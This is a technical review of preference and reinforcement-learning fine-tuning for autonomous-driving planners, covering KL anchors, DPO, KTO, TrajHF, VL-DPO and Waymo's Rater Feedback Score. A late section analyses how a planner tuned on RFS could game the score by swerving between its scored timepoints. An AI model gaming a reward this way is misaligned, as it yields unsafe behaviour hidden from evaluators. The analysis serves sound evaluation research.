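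Dividing by the standard deviation can make small differences in reward count as much as large ones. Suppose that all four candidates follow the cyclist and earn −5.02, −5.04, −5.10 and −5.12. Their advantages are again 1.21, 0.73, −0.73 and −1.21, so the update gives a few centimetres between four followers as much weight as it gave the difference between an early and a late pass. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* warns that a group with similar rewards gives little signal, but the update doesn't shrink to match unless the rewards are practically identical. SCORP, one of the methods in that survey, uses the spread of rewards within each group to decide whether to apply the update.

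### What an anchor does

Without an anchor, reinforcement learning tends to reduce variety even when variety does no harm. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves this for a simple choice among several good options and a bad one. With small enough updates, GRPO learns to avoid the bad option, but it also ends up always choosing the same good one. A good option that happens to come up more often gets reinforced more often, so it comes up even more. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that pure reward maximisation concentrates on the single best output even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, so a better reward doesn't solve the problem.

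The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained planner $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[R(x,o)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the tuned planner's own samples. The best possible planner under this objective has a simple form:

$$p^*(x \mid o) = \frac{1}{Z(o)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid o)\; e^{R(x,o)/\beta}$$

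$Z(o)$ just makes the probabilities add up to 1. So tuning multiplies each trajectory's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward. If the pretrained planner passes the cyclist 30% of the time, passing earns 1 more than following, and $\beta$ is 0.5, then passing gets a factor of $e^2$, or 7.39. The new share of passes is

$$\frac{0.3\times 7.39}{0.3\times 7.39 + 0.7} = 0.76$$

A manoeuvre that starts at 2% probability rises to 13% with the same reward advantage. A manoeuvre that starts at zero stays there however large its reward, because the reward only multiplies the existing probability. An engineer has to add an entirely new manoeuvre to the planner some other way, such as by imitation.

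TrajHF's anchor works in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues sample denoising sequences from the frozen pretrained planner and train the current planner to keep them probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x_{0:T}\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,o)\Big]$$

The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}$. Apart from a constant, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}$ is the forward KL divergence from the pretrained planner to the tuned one. In the cyclist example, where passing again earns 1 more than following, the two directions give these shares of passes:

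| Anchor weight | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 93% |

When the anchor is strong, the forward and reverse penalties have nearly the same effect. When it is weak, following almost disappears under the reverse penalty but remains in 7% of cases under the forward penalty. The reverse penalty is better at preventing new kinds of trajectories because it becomes enormous for anything the pretrained planner would almost never do. The forward penalty hardly discourages a small amount of new behaviour.

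Language models show a similar pattern. In *ARMOR* (2026), strengthening a reverse-KL penalty sharply reduced the reverse divergence, but the forward divergence stayed much larger, which suggests that the model had dropped some of its earlier ways of reasoning. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that a reverse-KL objective led to one style of solution, while a forward-KL objective led to several. The paper compares the forward penalty to an "anchor dataset" that the model keeps rehearsing, which is close to what TrajHF does.

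In TrajHF, the forward KL measures the distance to the old planner, so reducing it preserves the old planner's behaviour. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) associates forward KL with more forgetting, but there it measures the distance to new training data, and matching that data pulls probability away from old behaviour.

Li and colleagues also varied the anchor weight and tested each planner on clips of aggressive driving:

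| Anchor weight $\alpha$ | Minimum ADE | Mean ADE | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.775 | 1.491 | 0.360 |
| 0.1 | 0.749 | 1.180 | 0.360 |
| 0.01 | 0.812 | 1.135 | 0.337 |
| 0.001 | 0.876 | 1.124 | 0.255 |
| 0 | 0.913 | 1.130 | 0.249 |

Li and colleagues chose an anchor weight of 0.001 for their main experiment. At that weight, the planner lost almost as much diversity as it did with no anchor. With the strongest anchor, it kept all its diversity, achieved 85% of the largest reduction in mean ADE and also lowered its minimum ADE. Li and colleagues interpret the lower mean ADE at small weights as more aggressive driving, but mean ADE also falls when a planner produces less varied trajectories. Their human evaluators judged only the 0.001 version, so it is unknown whether the planner with the strongest anchor would have seemed just as aggressive.

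### Training on pairs without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the sampling. They start from the formula for the best planner under a reverse-KL anchor and solve it for the reward:

$$R(x,o) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(x\mid o)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid o)} + \beta\log Z(o)$$

$Z(o)$ is too expensive to compute, because it adds up over all possible trajectories. But the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both trajectories belong to the same scene, so $Z(o)$ cancels. This leaves a loss that contains nothing but the probabilities of the preferred trajectory $x_w$ and the rejected trajectory $x_l$:

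$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_w\mid o)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w\mid o)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_l\mid o)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l\mid o)}\right)$$

The two planners are identical at the start of training, so the expression in brackets, the scaled log-ratio gap, is 0 and the loss is 0.693. When the gap reaches 1, the loss falls to 0.313. With $\beta = 0.5$ and passing preferred to following, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of passing by 7.39. This raises the probability of passing from 30% to 76%, the same increase as with an explicit reward advantage of 1.

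If judges disagree, training has a natural stopping point. When 73% prefer passing, for example, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 1. With only one verdict per pair, as in many driving datasets, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the planner moves toward always passing unless training stops early. Pairs that the planner already ranks correctly carry less weight, though. A pair gets 50% of the maximum weight at a gap of 0 and 27% at a gap of 1.

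DPO's loss also depends only on the ratio of the two trajectories' probabilities. If both become half as probable, the loss doesn't change, and the lost probability goes to trajectories that nobody compared. This is one reason to combine DPO with ordinary imitation of good trajectories, as Xu and colleagues do in VL-DPO.

The loss requires trajectory probabilities, which the token planner gives exactly and a diffusion planner would have to approximate. A frozen copy of the planner generates 12 trajectories per scene, and Gemini, which doesn't have to run in the car, picks the best. The loss is averaged over 11 pairs, each matching the best trajectory with one of the others.

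Rafailov and colleagues call DPO "RL-free", but researchers often group it with reinforcement learning because it has the same goal as reinforcement learning with a learned reward and a reverse-KL anchor. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) explains that DPO uses the known solution to that problem to avoid running a reinforcement learning algorithm. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) includes DPO while describing it as removing the reinforcement learning loop. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* puts the two in separate families because DPO learns from preferred and rejected pairs, while reinforcement learning uses a reward for each sampled trajectory.

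All of VL-DPO's trajectories come from the frozen planner, before tuning begins. If the tuned planner starts to swing out too far around cyclists, no preference pair will contain that mistake. GRPO samples from the current planner at every update, so the mistake would appear in a sampled group and receive a low reward, provided the reward measures it.

### Judgements that don't come in pairs

A person can say that a drive was bad without having seen a better one. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner, EMPlan, on separate sets of desirable and undesirable trajectories. EMPlan adjusts 256 template trajectories to fit the scene, scores each one and drives the highest-scoring one. The scores also determine the probability of each trajectory.

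The method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), uses the same log-ratio as DPO for a single trajectory, $r_\theta = \log p_\theta(x\mid o) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid o)$, and compares it with a reference level $z_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))\big) & \text{if } x \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\big(1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta))\big) & \text{if } x \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

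The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable examples count in the loss. With a weight of 1, a desirable trajectory at the reference level has a loss of 0.5, which falls to 0.27 when its scaled difference from that level reaches 1. DPO updates the planner at nearly full strength when it ranks a pair badly wrong, whereas KTO updates it most strongly on examples near the reference level and very little on those far on the wrong side. This limits the damage from wrong labels but can also leave serious mistakes uncorrected.

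The labels in EMPlan come from a formula:

$$R = 0.1\log S_{\text{im}} + 0.5\log \text{NC} + 0.5\log \text{DAC} + \log\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

$S_{\text{im}}$ measures similarity to human driving, and the other terms come from PDMS. Chen and colleagues keep the quarter of candidates closest to the recorded trajectory. They label those with a reward above −0.6 desirable and those below −1.0 undesirable, and use the rest to set the reference level. A collision with another road user makes the reward minus infinity, so a candidate that collides is undesirable. But a pass that makes full progress, stays comfortable and comes too close to an oncoming car scores −0.54 before the similarity term. It is labeled undesirable only if $S_{\text{im}}$ is below about 1%, and desirable if $S_{\text{im}}$ is above 54%. Chen and colleagues describe the desirable set as strictly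 safe, but their thresholds don't guarantee this.

Tuning raised EMPlan's PDMS from 88.3 to 89.6. Chen and colleagues combined KTO with a second loss that trains the combined reward directly. Replacing this second loss with the pretraining loss gave 89.0. They don't report results for the second loss alone, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the unpaired preferences. As with DriveDPO, nearly the same metric was used to produce the labels and evaluate the result.

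The loss itself would work with labels from people. A passenger could mark a drive as bad with one button, and the carmaker wouldn't have to find a better drive of the same scene to compare it with. Takeovers fit this format better than they fit DPO, but the carmaker would still have to reconstruct the plan that the driver interrupted.

### Is it human feedback?

TrajHF has "human feedback" in its name, and Li and colleagues define their problem in terms of trajectories that people have ranked. Their algorithm uses no rankings. The reward is a formula for how close a sample comes to the recorded trajectory of an aggressive driver:

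$$r = -\tfrac12\, d_{\text{avg}} - \tfrac12\, d_{\text{final}}$$

Here $d_{\text{avg}}$ is the average difference in position and $d_{\text{final}}$ is the difference at the last waypoint. Both use a smooth L1 distance, which is roughly quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. TrajHF does not learn a reward model from comparisons. Nobody judges the planner's samples during training, and the evaluators who compared the finished planners did not influence the reward.

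"Reinforcement learning from style-labelled demonstrations" would be a more accurate name for TrajHF's method. People shaped the data through their takeovers and style labels, which is human feedback in a loose sense, but feedback usually means a response to what the system did. TrajHF gives the same reward to any sample at the same distance from the recorded path. A pass that leaves a cyclist more room than the recorded driver did loses reward for deviating from that path, even if every passenger would prefer it.

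The reward formula also closely resembles an equal mix of ADE and FDE, the two measures that Li and colleagues reject as guides to driving style. The reward also changes what the planner learns from varied data. Suppose that in similar scenes 90% of aggressive drivers pass 3 metres from the lane's centre and 10% stay on it. Imitation would reproduce the 90–10 split. With the usual one-metre threshold between small and large errors, the expected reward is highest if the planner always drives 2.89 metres from the centre. Reinforcement learning on this reward therefore narrows the planner's range of aggressive driving toward the middle of that range, which fits the loss of diversity that Li and colleagues measured.

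*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents DIAL, a later system from Li Auto that comes closer to real human feedback. DIAL uses GRPO with scores from Waymo's trained raters. Its reward is a variant of the Rater Feedback Score (RFS), so the recorded drive gets no special treatment. However, the raters did their scoring before training and never saw what the tuned planner produced.

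Lu and colleagues changed the score for training because they expected the planner to exploit it. The official RFS checks a plan at only two moments, so the plan could deviate between them. The training version checks it every second. They also replaced the highest of the three scores with a sum of all three, giving more weight to higher ratings. In the cyclist scene, a rater gave 10 to passing, 9 to following and 8 to braking hard. Following earns 90% as much as passing under the official score, but 67% as much under DIAL's main setting, assuming that each plan matches only one of the rated trajectories. The training reward therefore favours passing more strongly than the rater did.

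Training can't reinforce a manoeuvre the planner never samples, so DIAL also uses labels to vary what it samples. During imitation learning, the planner receives one of eight labels, such as "lane change left" or "decelerate", which software derives from the shape of the recorded trajectory. During reinforcement learning, it generates two trajectories under each label, so every group of 16 contains different manoeuvres. In the car, a small classifier chooses the label.

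Lu and colleagues trained on 338 rated sequences and tested on another 100. The RFS rose from 7.70 to 8.21. When all 16 samples in a group shared one label, the best RFS was between 7.73 and 7.99, depending on how they chose the label, and every version declined by the end of training. In one, the score on the training scenes kept rising to 8.16 while the score on the test scenes fell. DIAL's weak reverse-KL anchor wasn't enough to prevent these declines.

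This is good evidence that varied groups help. Lu and colleagues have weaker evidence that ordinary imitation leaves out the manoeuvres people prefer. For four other planners, even the best of 128 samples scored below the recorded human drive's 8.13, while their own label-conditioned planner exceeded that score with about eight. But it did so even when every sample used the recorded driver's own label, so variety between manoeuvres can't be the whole explanation. Their planner was also better to begin with, and they didn't test it without labels. The 8.21 is probably a little high, because they used the same 100 test sequences to choose the best checkpoint and to compare settings.

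## Whether preference training beats imitating chosen trajectories

Once someone has picked out good trajectories, the simplest way to use them is to imitate them. Imitation uses the same loss as pretraining and requires no reward or sampling during training. Reinforcement learning and DPO are worth the extra work only if they produce a better planner than imitating the same trajectories.

Imitation can substantially change which manoeuvre the car chooses, without preference training. Suppose the original planner passes the cyclist 30% of the time, and a judge who always prefers passing picks the best of 12 samples. At least one of the 12 is a pass in 98.6% of scenes, so a planner that imitates the judge's picks perfectly will pass 98.6% of the time.

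Imitation doesn't use the rejected trajectories. Suppose a judge chose a pass that left a cyclist 1.5 metres of clearance and rejected one that left half a metre. Imitation makes the wide pass more probable, but it may also make the narrow one more probable, because the network generalises between similar trajectories. DPO trains the planner to favour the wide pass over the narrow one. GRPO does much the same if the planner samples both and the wide pass gets a higher reward.

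In a fair test, preference training and imitation would start from the same pretrained planner, use the same preferred trajectories and select the final plan in the same way. Few published experiments meet all three conditions.

### Two ways to learn from the same aggressive clips

TrajHF comes close. Li and colleagues took one pretrained diffusion planner and tuned it in two ways on the same 3,835 clips of aggressive driving. One copy imitated the clips, using the noise-prediction loss from pretraining. The other learned by GRPO, with a reward for staying close to the recorded driver. These are the errors on separate test clips:

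| Test clips | Planner | Min. ADE | Mean ADE | Min. FDE | Mean FDE | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Original | 0.775 | 1.491 | 2.029 | 4.058 | 0.3600 |
| Aggressive | Imitation | 0.725 | 1.252 | 1.828 | 3.242 | 0.3919 |
| Aggressive | Reinforcement learning | 0.876 | 1.124 | 2.234 | 2.924 | 0.2551 |
| Ordinary | Original | 0.367 | 1.042 | 0.813 | 2.665 | 0.2612 |
| Ordinary | Imitation | 0.691 | 1.232 | 1.753 | 3.133 | 0.3194 |
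| Ordinary | Reinforcement learning | 0.582 | 0.908 | 1.401 | 2.277 | 0.2353 |

On the aggressive clips, reinforcement learning cut the mean ADE by 25% and imitation cut it by 16%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning makes the planner more aggressive on average. But the reward used in reinforcement learning closely resembled these error measures, which gave it an advantage over imitation.

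Much of the improvement probably came from narrowing the spread of candidate trajectories. In the original planner, the average candidate's ADE was 0.72 higher than the closest candidate's. This gap was 0.53 after imitation and 0.25 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also left the closest candidate 13% farther from the human's path than before any tuning, whereas imitation brought it closer.

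Reinforcement learning does better if the car follows a single random sample, because the mean then matters most, but imitation does better if a good selector chooses among many candidates, because the minimum then matters more. Engineers could also narrow the spread of an imitation-trained planner's plans with little effort, by adding less fresh noise during denoising or by picking the most central of several samples. Li and colleagues did not compare reinforcement learning with either method.

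On ordinary driving, imitating aggressive clips made all four errors worse. Reinforcement learning raised the minimum ADE by 59% but lowered the mean ADE by 13%, and Li and colleagues conclude that it generalises better. The comparison is uneven because only the reinforcement learning loss included an anchor to the pretrained planner. Mixing some ordinary clips into the imitation data would have served a similar purpose. But the anchor was so weak that it made little difference on the aggressive clips, so it may not explain much of the difference on ordinary driving either. GRPO also learns from trajectories the planner already samples, which may disturb the planner's other behaviour less than imitation does.

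With the strongest anchor that Li and colleagues tried, which preserved the planner's variety, reinforcement learning balances minimum and mean ADE better. On the aggressive clips, the planner nearly matches imitation on the minimum and still beats it on the mean, though by 0.07 instead of 0.13.

### How the evaluators judged the two planners

Human judgements are better evidence of a change in style. Li and colleagues had five annotators judge whether each tuned planner's plans matched the aggressive style better than the original planner's, with ties allowed. They rated the planner tuned by reinforcement learning better than or equal to the original in 75.2% of cases, and the one tuned by imitation in 65.3%.

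Ties count as successes in this measure, so a planner identical to the original would score 100%. The scores therefore show only how often annotators preferred the original outright, which was 24.8% of the time against reinforcement learning and 34.7% against imitation. Li and colleagues don't report the number of ties, which could change the ranking. If both tuned planners tied with the original in 20% of comparisons, reinforcement learning won 55% and imitation won 45%. If reinforcement learning tied in 40% and imitation in 20%, reinforcement learning won only 35%, compared with imitation's 45%. A direct comparison between the two tuned planners would have settled the ranking, but the annotators never made one.

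Li and colleagues also hand-picked 199 clips where the original planner clearly missed the expected style. If these came from the 317 aggressive test clips, they make up 63% of that set. Almost any change is likely to help on such clips. Even new samples from the original planner might look better, if some of its earlier plans were unusually poor by chance. This selection favours both tuned planners, so it may inflate both percentages without creating the gap between them.

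The ten-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is a little over twice its standard error if each clip is treated as one independent judgement per planner. The annotators regularly label driving styles for work, so they probably use a definition of aggression close to the one behind the training data. That makes them suitable judges of whether the planner learned the label.

### A benchmark score from another planner

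In the TrajHF abstract, Li and colleagues say that the method maintains safety constraints and report a PDMS of 93.95 on NAVSIM. That score comes from a separate planner, which they trained without any Li Auto data to keep the comparison with other methods fair. They describe no aggressive tuning for it. Software also filtered 100 candidates per scene before the benchmark scored the chosen plan. A good filter can remove most of a planner's dangerous samples, and they don't report the score without it.

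The 93.95 is therefore not evidence that the aggressive planner is safe. Li and colleagues give no collision rate for that planner, and its reward measured only distance from a recorded path. Shang and colleagues similarly criticize TrajHF for aligning driving style without explicitly considering safety. In the first scene Li and colleagues illustrate, vulnerable road users and a parked vehicle are ahead in the car's lane, and another vehicle is in the oncoming lane. The original planner tends to follow the road users, while the tuned planner goes around them in the oncoming lane. The pass may be well judged, but Li and colleagues don't report how much room the planner left.

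The paper later got a new title, *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025). The new abstract omits the 93.95 score and describes performance only as comparable to the state of the art. It refers to "diverse driving styles" but mentions no test of a defensive one. The original version's tuning experiments covered only aggressive driving.

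### Adding comparisons to imitation

VL-DPO separates imitation from preference training more clearly. Xu and colleagues tuned one MotionLM-type planner in several ways and scored the results with Waymo's Rater Feedback Score (RFS):

| Tuning | RFS | ADE over 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| DPO on Gemini's choices | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the top-rated trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
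| Imitation, plus DPO on the raters' choices | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation, plus DPO on Gemini's choices | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

(Another table in the paper gives the untuned planner's ADE as 3.20 metres.)

The abstract reports that VL-DPO increased RFS by 11.94%, but imitation alone accounts for 0.55 of the 0.87 points. DPO on Gemini's choices added the other 0.32. DPO without imitation added only 0.15 and made the ADE considerably worse. This fits a known weakness of DPO, which can move probability to trajectories that nobody compared. The quality of the samples probably mattered too, since Gemini chose among the original planner's own candidates and its picks had an average RFS of just 7.30. Comparing two mediocre plans can teach the planner which direction is better, but it doesn't give the planner an example of a good plan, as imitating a highly rated trajectory does.

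Comparing the third and fourth rows comes closest to testing whether preference training beats imitating chosen trajectories. Both planners imitated the top-rated trajectory in each scene, but the one in the fourth row also learned from the raters' comparisons of that trajectory with the two others. This raised the RFS by 0.17 and cut the ADE by 0.41 metres, so the rejected trajectories evidently contained useful information that imitation didn't use.

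Training on Gemini's choices gave a higher RFS than training on the raters' choices. Xu and colleagues suggest that human ratings can be noisy and that Gemini's comparisons are more informative. But Gemini provided more pairs, 11 per scene against the raters' three. Its pairs also included the planner's own samples, so they could correct mistakes the planner was making. Since RFS is based on the raters' opinions, the number and source of the pairs are more likely explanations than better judgement by Gemini. A fair comparison of the judges would have both rank the same trajectories.

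The source of the training labels is also unclear. Xu, Lin and colleagues, who built the dataset, say Waymo released ratings only for the 479 validation segments. Yet in the VL-DPO paper, Xu and colleagues describe a training set of 2,037 examples and imitation of the highest-rated trajectory in each. Unreleased ratings are the most likely source, because five of the six VL-DPO authors work at Waymo and the team also used Waymo's proprietary map and traffic-light data. If they instead trained on some of the validation ratings, their scores could be too high, although they describe their test ratings as held out. Either way, outside researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly with the public data. Xu and colleagues also warn that their scores aren't comparable with the public leaderboard, because they used different pretraining data and inputs.

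### Three entries in Waymo's challenge

Waymo's 2025 driving challenge seems to offer a direct comparison of rewards. The entries described in *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025), *HMVLM* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) and *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) all started from Qwen2.5 models and wrote out waypoints as text, but they used reinforcement learning differently.

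| | AutoVLA | HMVLM | Poutine |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFS on the hidden test | 7.556 | 7.736 | 7.986 |
| Reward | ADE | No reinforcement learning | RFS |
| Driving data | Waymo, nuPlan and nuScenes | Waymo | Waymo and Japanese driving (CoVLA) |

The planners differ in too many other ways for these three scores to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning or the choice of reward. The scores therefore don't support Xu, Lin and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning is effective, particularly when the reward matches the final metric. They also don't show that rewarding ADE is worse than using no reinforcement learning.

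The models also differ in their driving data and in how they generate the written explanations they learn from. HMVLM also smooths its trajectories, and it trained on the validation segments as well as the training segments. The ranking depends on the scenes too. RFS is an average over 11 categories, and on May 22, 2025, AutoVLA had the top score in one of them, a set of especially hard scenes called Spotlight. HMVLM's scores ranged from 8.67 in construction zones to 6.73 on Spotlight, with 7.39 around cyclists.

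Poutine provides a cleaner comparison, because Rowe and colleagues submitted the planner both before and after reinforcement learning. It scored 7.91 before and 7.99 after. Poutine was therefore already 0.17 ahead of HMVLM, and reinforcement learning added only 0.08. On the raters' scale, needless braking lowers a score by one point, so the gain is equivalent to avoiding that fault in about one scene in 13.

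Changes to pretraining had larger effects. On the validation set, the planner scored 8.12 before reinforcement learning. Without the Japanese driving data it scored 7.95, and without the written explanations 7.94. (These scores can't be set beside the hidden-test ones, since the same planner scored 0.21 lower on the hidden test.)

Even the before-and-after comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning beats imitation, because some of the 0.08 gain may come from extra scenes. The reinforcement learning stage used 479 rated validation scenes that the planner hadn't trained on, adding 24% to Waymo's 2,037 training segments. Rowe and colleagues didn't try imitating the top-rated trajectories in those scenes, although VL-DPO's results suggest that this could have helped at least as much. To check that the method generalises, they tuned on 416 of the scenes and tested on the other 63. RFS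 rose there too, but 63 scenes are too few to measure a small gain precisely.

### Why ADE and the raters disagree

ADE may still be a poor reward. Xu, Lin and colleagues plotted ADE against RFS for 19 submissions and found only a mild relationship. An entry called WayNet had one of the best ADEs, at 2.8 metres, but a much lower RFS than most. HMVLM had a worse ADE than many, at 3.07 metres, but one of the highest RFS values. In VL-DPO, training on the raters' pairs gave a better ADE than training on Gemini's pairs, but a worse RFS.

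One reason is that ADE treats errors in every direction alike, while RFS tolerates four times as much error lengthways as sideways. Suppose that the car is travelling at 11 metres per second and a rater has given 10 to a trajectory that passes the cyclist:

| Plan | Distance after 3 seconds | Distance after 5 seconds | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same path, but faster | 3.5 m ahead | 7 m ahead | 10 |
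| Same speed, but off to the side | 1.5 m | 2.7 m | 4 |

The second plan is less than half as far from the rated trajectory as the first, yet it gets the lowest possible score, assuming no other rated trajectory is closer. RFS's stricter scoring is justified here because 1.5 metres sideways can be the difference between clearing the cyclist and hitting them.

The other reason is that the raters didn't always like the recorded drive best. A planner that reproduced every recorded drive in the validation set would have an ADE of zero against those drives but an RFS of only 8.13. Using ADE as the reward trains the planner to copy the recorded driver even in scenes where a rater thought that driver braked needlessly.

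Tian and Goel's poor results with preference pairs ranked by ADE support the same view. Waymo's challenge lacks an experiment that tunes the same planner separately with each reward.

### The best scores of late 2026

As of October 2026, the highest published score on Waymo's hidden test is 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). The previous best was 8.079, from the planner DriveMA-4B. *NativeDrive* (2026) reports 7.86, the highest score among the planners without reinforcement learning in its own comparison, but Poutine had already reached 7.91 before its reinforcement learning stage.

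| Planner | Hidden-test RFS | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| NativeDrive | 7.86 | None |
| MindVLA-U1 + RL | 7.87 | Yes |
| Poutine, before the last stage | 7.91 | None |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-RL | 7.91 | Yes |
| Poutine | 7.99 | Yes, rewarding RFS |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with Seo and Joa's controller | 8.14 | Earlier, for a different goal |

The two groups overlap, so whether a planner used reinforcement learning is a poor predictor of its rank. Seo and Joa also set the record without tuning a planner on the raters' scores. They used Alpamayo 1.5, which writes a short explanation of what it should do and then generates a trajectory in ten steps, guided by that text. Its developers had used reinforcement learning to make the explanation and trajectory agree. Instead of changing the planner, Seo and Joa trained a small controller to set how strongly the text influences each step. They trained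 it on 120 rated validation scenes and tested it on 358 others.

On those 358 scenes, the planner scored 8.236 without the controller and 8.303 with the best version of it. If the gain on the hidden test was similar, Alpamayo would have scored about 8.07 without the controller, nearly equal to the previous record. Most of the result would then come from the original planner.

Seo and Joa also tried reward-ranked fine-tuning, which samples trajectories, keeps those with the highest reward and imitates them. This lowered the planner's score to 8.191, while a GRPO-style method reached 8.249. These scores are not a clean comparison of reinforcement learning and imitation, because the two methods trained different things. The fine-tuning changed the part of the planner that generates trajectories, whereas GRPO adjusted only the influence of the text. With 120 training scenes, the fine-tuning could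 overfit far more easily. GRPO's gain over the unchanged planner was also tiny, at 0.013, and simply fixing the text's influence at 75% gave 8.241.

### Whether training on RFS games the score

Poutine's reward is the score used to rank the entries, plus a bonus for writing the trajectory in the right format. Rowe and colleagues never had the ratings for the hidden test, so Poutine can't have gamed it by memorising them. But the test uses the same scoring formula as the reward, so it can't show whether a planner is exploiting that formula.

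RFS scores a plan only at three and five seconds, but a car that replans several times a second drives only the first fraction of a second of each plan. A plan could swerve toward a cyclist in the first second and lose no points if it was back on course by the third. Poutine outputs one waypoint per second, and the official score doesn't directly depend on the first, second or fourth. Only the anchor and the planner's earlier training keep those waypoints sensible. Comparing ADE or collision rates before and after tuning could show whether they got worse, but Rowe and colleagues report only RFS.

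A planner can score higher than the recorded human drive without gaming RFS, because the raters took points off some human drives. Alpamayo scored 8.236 even though Seo and Joa hadn't tuned it on RFS, while the human drives scored 8.13 on a slightly different set of scenes.

In *AR-WAM* (2026), tuning on PDMS, the NAVSIM benchmark's own score, raised it from 91.6 to 94.0. The gains came from progress and from staying on the road, while the time-to-collision score fell. This trade-off is visible because PDMS has separate terms. Waymo's raters combine all their criteria into one number, so a planner could become more efficient but less safe, and no one could tell from its RFS.

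A closed-loop test would be more informative, but Xu, Lin and colleagues kept their benchmark open-loop because realistic sensor simulation requires too many resources. Seo and Joa ran closed-loop tests in another simulator, Alpasim, but they report results only for a controller trained to reduce displacement errors, not for the one trained on RFS. With this controller, the car completed 262 of 300 scenes without an at-fault collision or leaving the road, compared with 252 for the unchanged planner, and at-fault collisions fell from 13 to 7. Each scene was run only once, so the difference of ten scenes could be chance.

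## Making driving style measurable and adjustable

A single number such as the Rater Feedback Score can't show whether tuning made a planner bolder or just better. To adjust style deliberately, engineers need to measure it separately. Five quantities cover most of what people mean by aggressive and defensive driving:

| Quantity | Definition | Bolder driving |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Speed compared with the limit, or with other drivers in the same place | Faster |
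| Time headway | Gap to the vehicle ahead, divided by the car's own speed | Shorter |
| Time to collision | Gap divided by the speed at which it is closing | Shorter |
| Accepted gap | Time until an oncoming or crossing vehicle arrives, at the moment the car goes | Shorter |
| Overtaking and yielding | How often the car goes first when it could also wait | More often |

No single quantity is enough to measure how cautiously a car is driving. Suppose the car is 15 metres behind the cyclist and doing 10 metres per second, while the cyclist does 5. The time headway is 1.5 seconds and the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the car then closes to 3 metres and matches the cyclist's speed, the headway falls to 0.6 seconds, but the time to collision becomes infinite because the gap has stopped shrinking. The car is tailgating, but it would look perfectly cautious if we measured only time to collision.

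The same quantities also reflect skill, legality and efficiency, which are distinct from style. Style is a choice between margins that a competent, law-abiding driver might reasonably keep. Skill is how well the car carries out that choice, and nobody wants less of it. Driving at 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone is illegal, even if the carmaker offers it as a style setting. Efficiency is a result, and driving boldly doesn't improve it if the car only reaches the next red light sooner.

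### Is passing the cyclist aggressive?

Suppose passing the cyclist is legal and takes six seconds in the oncoming lane. If the road ahead is visibly empty and the car leaves plenty of room, the pass shows only competence, because cautious and bold drivers would both accept the risk. A planner that stays behind may be cautious, or it may have failed to recognise that the road is clear.

Driving style starts to matter in a pass when another car is approaching. If a pass takes 6 seconds, a driver who pulls out only when the two cars would meet in 15 seconds or more has at least 9 seconds to spare, while a driver who pulls out with 8 seconds has 2. A single pass doesn't reveal either driver's limit, so it is more useful to measure the smallest gap, in seconds until the cars would meet, that each accepts over many encounters. A planner that passes with a gap of 7 seconds but waits with a gap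 of 12 in otherwise identical conditions has no consistent limit, which is a sign of poor skill rather than boldness.

If engineers label every pass as aggressive, following Li and colleagues' example, a cautious setting could end up following cyclists along empty roads.

### Labels that follow the scene

*StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025), the main benchmark for driving style, labels nearly 30,000 recorded scenes as aggressive, normal or conservative. It sorts the scenes by road layout and uses a vision-language model to describe what is happening in them. Each scene then gets one label from rules for its type of scene, based on measurements such as speed, acceleration and distance to other road users, and another from the vision-language model. The final label is aggressive if either label is aggressive, conservative only if both are, and normal otherwise.

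The benchmark's score is PDMS with thresholds that depend on driving style. The limits on acceleration and jerk are 20% looser for aggressive scenes and 20% tighter for conservative ones. The thresholds for progress and time to collision also change, but the rules on collisions and leaving the road don't.

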